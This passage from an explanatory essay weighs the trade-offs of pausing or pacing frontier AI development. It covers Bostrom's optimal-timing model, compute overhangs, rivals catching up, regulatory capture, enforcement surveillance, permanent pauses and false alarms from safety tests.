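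Other assumptions can favour launching earlier or later. Bostrom finds that people who are old, sick or poor generally have the most to gain from an early launch. Waiting would do much less harm if weaker AI or ordinary medicine first made progress against ageing. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait would carry less risk of death than a 10-year wait does now.

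Bostrom sums up the practical lesson as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would move quickly until they could build human-level AI, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully, because they can learn most about safety by studying the actual system.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about timing. In its main example, a one-month pause at the start of the takeoff raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 12%, for instance from 50% to 56%. Moving research chips to safety work during the pause more than doubles the benefit. Pauses that start later help less, and one that starts after about 16 months does more harm than good, because the existing models are already dangerous by then and research can prevent little future danger. Later pauses can be better than earlier ones if stronger models make safety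 research much more productive, as Bostrom expects. Nobody has measured that effect well enough to settle the disagreement.

### Do future generations count?

All of Bostrom's figures concern people who are already alive. If people not yet born count equally, delay does much less harm, because future generations can still be born after today's people die, but not after humanity goes extinct. The main danger of waiting is then that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered virus, destroys humanity in the meantime.

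If that chance is h per year and research cuts the danger from AI by a fraction q each year, the best time to launch is when the danger has fallen to h/(h + q). Suppose the danger starts at 50% and q is 10%. If only existing people count, the best wait in Bostrom's model is 9 years, when the danger is 19%. If future generations count and h is 0.1%, the best wait is 38 years, and the danger at launch is 0.9%. If h is 1%, the best wait is 17 years.

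Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) examines the same trade-off between AI and other dangers. It finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. Company and government leaders who hope to benefit personally may therefore launch AGI earlier than they should if future generations count.

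Bostrom didn't intend *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a complete answer. The paper focuses on existing people, and he wrote in a comment on it that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance". Häggström's *Full speed ahead* describes the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58, also fears being killed by AI before he reaches 65. Someone with that fear can favour a slowdown without giving any weight to future generations.

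### A rebound when the limits end

An overhang can include software ideas as well as unused chips. Suppose governments ban new frontier training for two years, but the number of AI chips keeps doubling every year and software efficiency keeps doubling every 4.5 months. By the end, developers would have four times as many chips and software about 40 times as efficient. If the ban ended overnight, they could train a model with 160 times the effective computing power of the last one. Society would have no chance to learn from the models in between.

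The harm in this example comes from the sudden jump, which safety researchers would have had two extra years to prepare for. The ban doesn't make AI more advanced than it would have been without it, since chips and software would have improved just as much.

An overhang is largest when the limits cover training but not its inputs. If the ban also stopped software research, only the fourfold increase in chips would remain. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for frontier models. A commenter on AI Impacts' blog expects many technologies to avoid a hardware overhang because they are limited by research on the technology itself. AI could be an exception if its bottleneck is computing power, which will keep getting cheaper during a pause.

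A gradual exit can spread out the jump. A 160-fold increase is a little over seven doublings, so if the agreement allowed one doubling every three months, developers would take about 22 months to use up the overhang. Pacing, which lets capabilities rise slowly from the start, would also leave a smaller overhang at the end.

Overhang is therefore mainly an argument against badly designed limits. However, lifting limits gradually works only while the parties keep to the agreement, and any agreement could collapse. Negotiators who expect their agreement to be fragile have reason to limit chip production and software research as well as training.

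### More developers at the frontier

A leading developer that pauses gives its rivals time to catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models such pauses, assumes that a rival six months behind would need about a year to catch up. Several developers, instead of one, might then be able to build a dangerous system.

Suppose each developer that reaches this point has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The total risk is 5% with one developer and 23% with five. The extra time would have to reduce each developer's risk to about 1% to bring the total for five back to 5%.

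How much rivals catch up depends on the form of the limit. A fixed ceiling on capability lets everyone below it catch up with the leader. A rule that halves every developer's speed preserves the gap, and a rival that needed six months to reach the leader's present capability now needs twelve. The objection is therefore strongest against a ceiling or a limit that applies only to the leader.

Better software also lets more people take part in AI development. If software efficiency kept doubling every 4.5 months, then in three years a three-month training run that now needs 13,000 chips would need only about 50. Bostrom warns that, in the extreme case, a pause could last until people could build dangerous AI on consumer hardware, which no government could control. An agreement that lasts many years would have to restrain software research too, or at least keep the results secret.

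A pause can also change who develops AI. Bostrom says that development might move underground or to less cooperative countries, or that a national security exemption might move it into military programmes. Those programmes would face less public scrutiny, and their safety researchers might be less competent.

Having more developers at the frontier could also be an advantage. Chan and colleagues note that the spread of AI capabilities could help preserve checks on power, because nobody could easily dominate the others. A slowdown that let rivals catch up might therefore reduce the risk of a seizure of power while raising the risk of an accident. Which effect matters more depends on whether one is more worried about AI systems themselves or about the people who control them.

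### Who would control the brake?

Companies could use safety as an excuse to limit competition. David Sacks accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended so they could "form a cartel", and of seeking an approval process that would override product liability. The Washington Free Beacon editorial *Hey Dario* (2026) agreed with him. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) says Europe has already chosen to rely on strict product liability, under rules that take effect on December 9.

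Some advocates of regulation are just as suspicious. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Karpf, who doesn't want Amodei to set the pace, points out that Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion.

According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the antitrust lawsuit over the companies' plans claims that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers. They might, for instance, pay the same price for products that improved more slowly.

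Pacing could protect established companies even if they acted in good faith. If complying with safety rules cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue from a company earning $50 billion, but half the revenue of one earning $100 million. Rules that apply only at the frontier would spare the smaller company until it became a serious competitor.

An equal speed limit would also help keep the leaders in front. Exempting smaller rivals would reduce this problem but let more developers reach dangerous capabilities.

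A government with the power to slow AI development could also use it to favour one company, though uniform limits on computing power would make that harder. Bostrom warns that a national moratorium could increase the risk that leaders use AI to seize power, especially if it exempted military work.

Amodei's proposal would let the government block a model only through "a well-defined administrative process", to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so weak. Lifland still supports giving the government this power, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh risks to the public against their own profits.

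Governments already have some of this power, as the temporary US ban on two Anthropic models showed. They would keep it without a pacing law, and a law with clear criteria and a right of appeal could make it harder to abuse.

The surveillance needed to enforce a slowdown is harder to limit. Inspectors can now concentrate on large data centres, which belong to companies and governments and hold little private information apart from records of users' queries. If 50 chips became enough to build a dangerous model, inspectors would need to monitor ordinary offices and universities. Restraining software research would slow the fall in the number of chips needed, but would require closer monitoring of researchers. Bostrom fears that the system for enforcing a pause could push the world toward totalitarianism. This is a serious objection to a ban lasting decades, but a much weaker one to a slowdown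 of a year or two.

### Temporary limits that never end

A pause could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who resolves to get into cold water and then hesitates at the edge. Each time the pause was due to end, leaders could decide to wait a little longer. These leaders and their successors would usually be neither very old nor very sick, so most of them would be able to wait.

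Competition would normally break this pattern, so the risk is greatest under a strictly enforced global ban, which would stop development everywhere. Bostrom also thinks a pause is more likely to last too long if it comes from a mass movement against AI than if officials adopt it for technical reasons.

An expiry date would help keep a limit from lasting too long. For example, a limit could end after two years unless two thirds of the member countries voted to renew it. But a minority could then end the limit while AI was still dangerous. If the limit instead renewed automatically unless two thirds voted to end it, a minority could keep it in place after it had stopped being useful. Negotiators have to choose which risk to accept.

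### False alarms

Any design for a slowdown could lead people to act on a false alarm, but some false alarms are worth accepting. Suppose a one-year pause would lower the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points if a warning is correct, and do nothing if it is wrong. If the pause must lower the expected risk by more than 0.75 points to be worthwhile, the warning needs more than a 7.5% chance of being right, so people should act even if nine out of ten such warnings are false.

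The calculation leaves out the effect on later warnings. Bostrom points out that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when they need one. Staying at full speed doesn't avoid this problem, because an ignored warning also loses credibility if no catastrophe follows.

Better rules for responding to tests can reduce false alarms. In one of Bostrom's models, a system with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each safety test 10% of the time, and a system with an 80% chance fails 80% of the time. A rule that required a pause after even one failure in five tests would stop the first system 41% of the time. A rule that required at least four failures would almost never stop the first system but would stop the second 74% of the time.

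The stricter rule would also, more than 99% of the time, let through a system with a 20% chance of catastrophe. Tests this crude can identify the worst systems but can't show that a system is safe.

Unlike a fixed ban, a waiting period for new models also limits the harm from a false alarm, because it has little effect if AI research doesn't accelerate.

Bostrom most favours a pause in which the leader uses up its own lead, since this needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. If the United States and China were level, he thinks they might instead suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period, while inspectors checked that the biggest data centres were idle. A short suspension would be less likely to be abused or become permanent, but it would provide far less time than Lifland thinks alignment needs.
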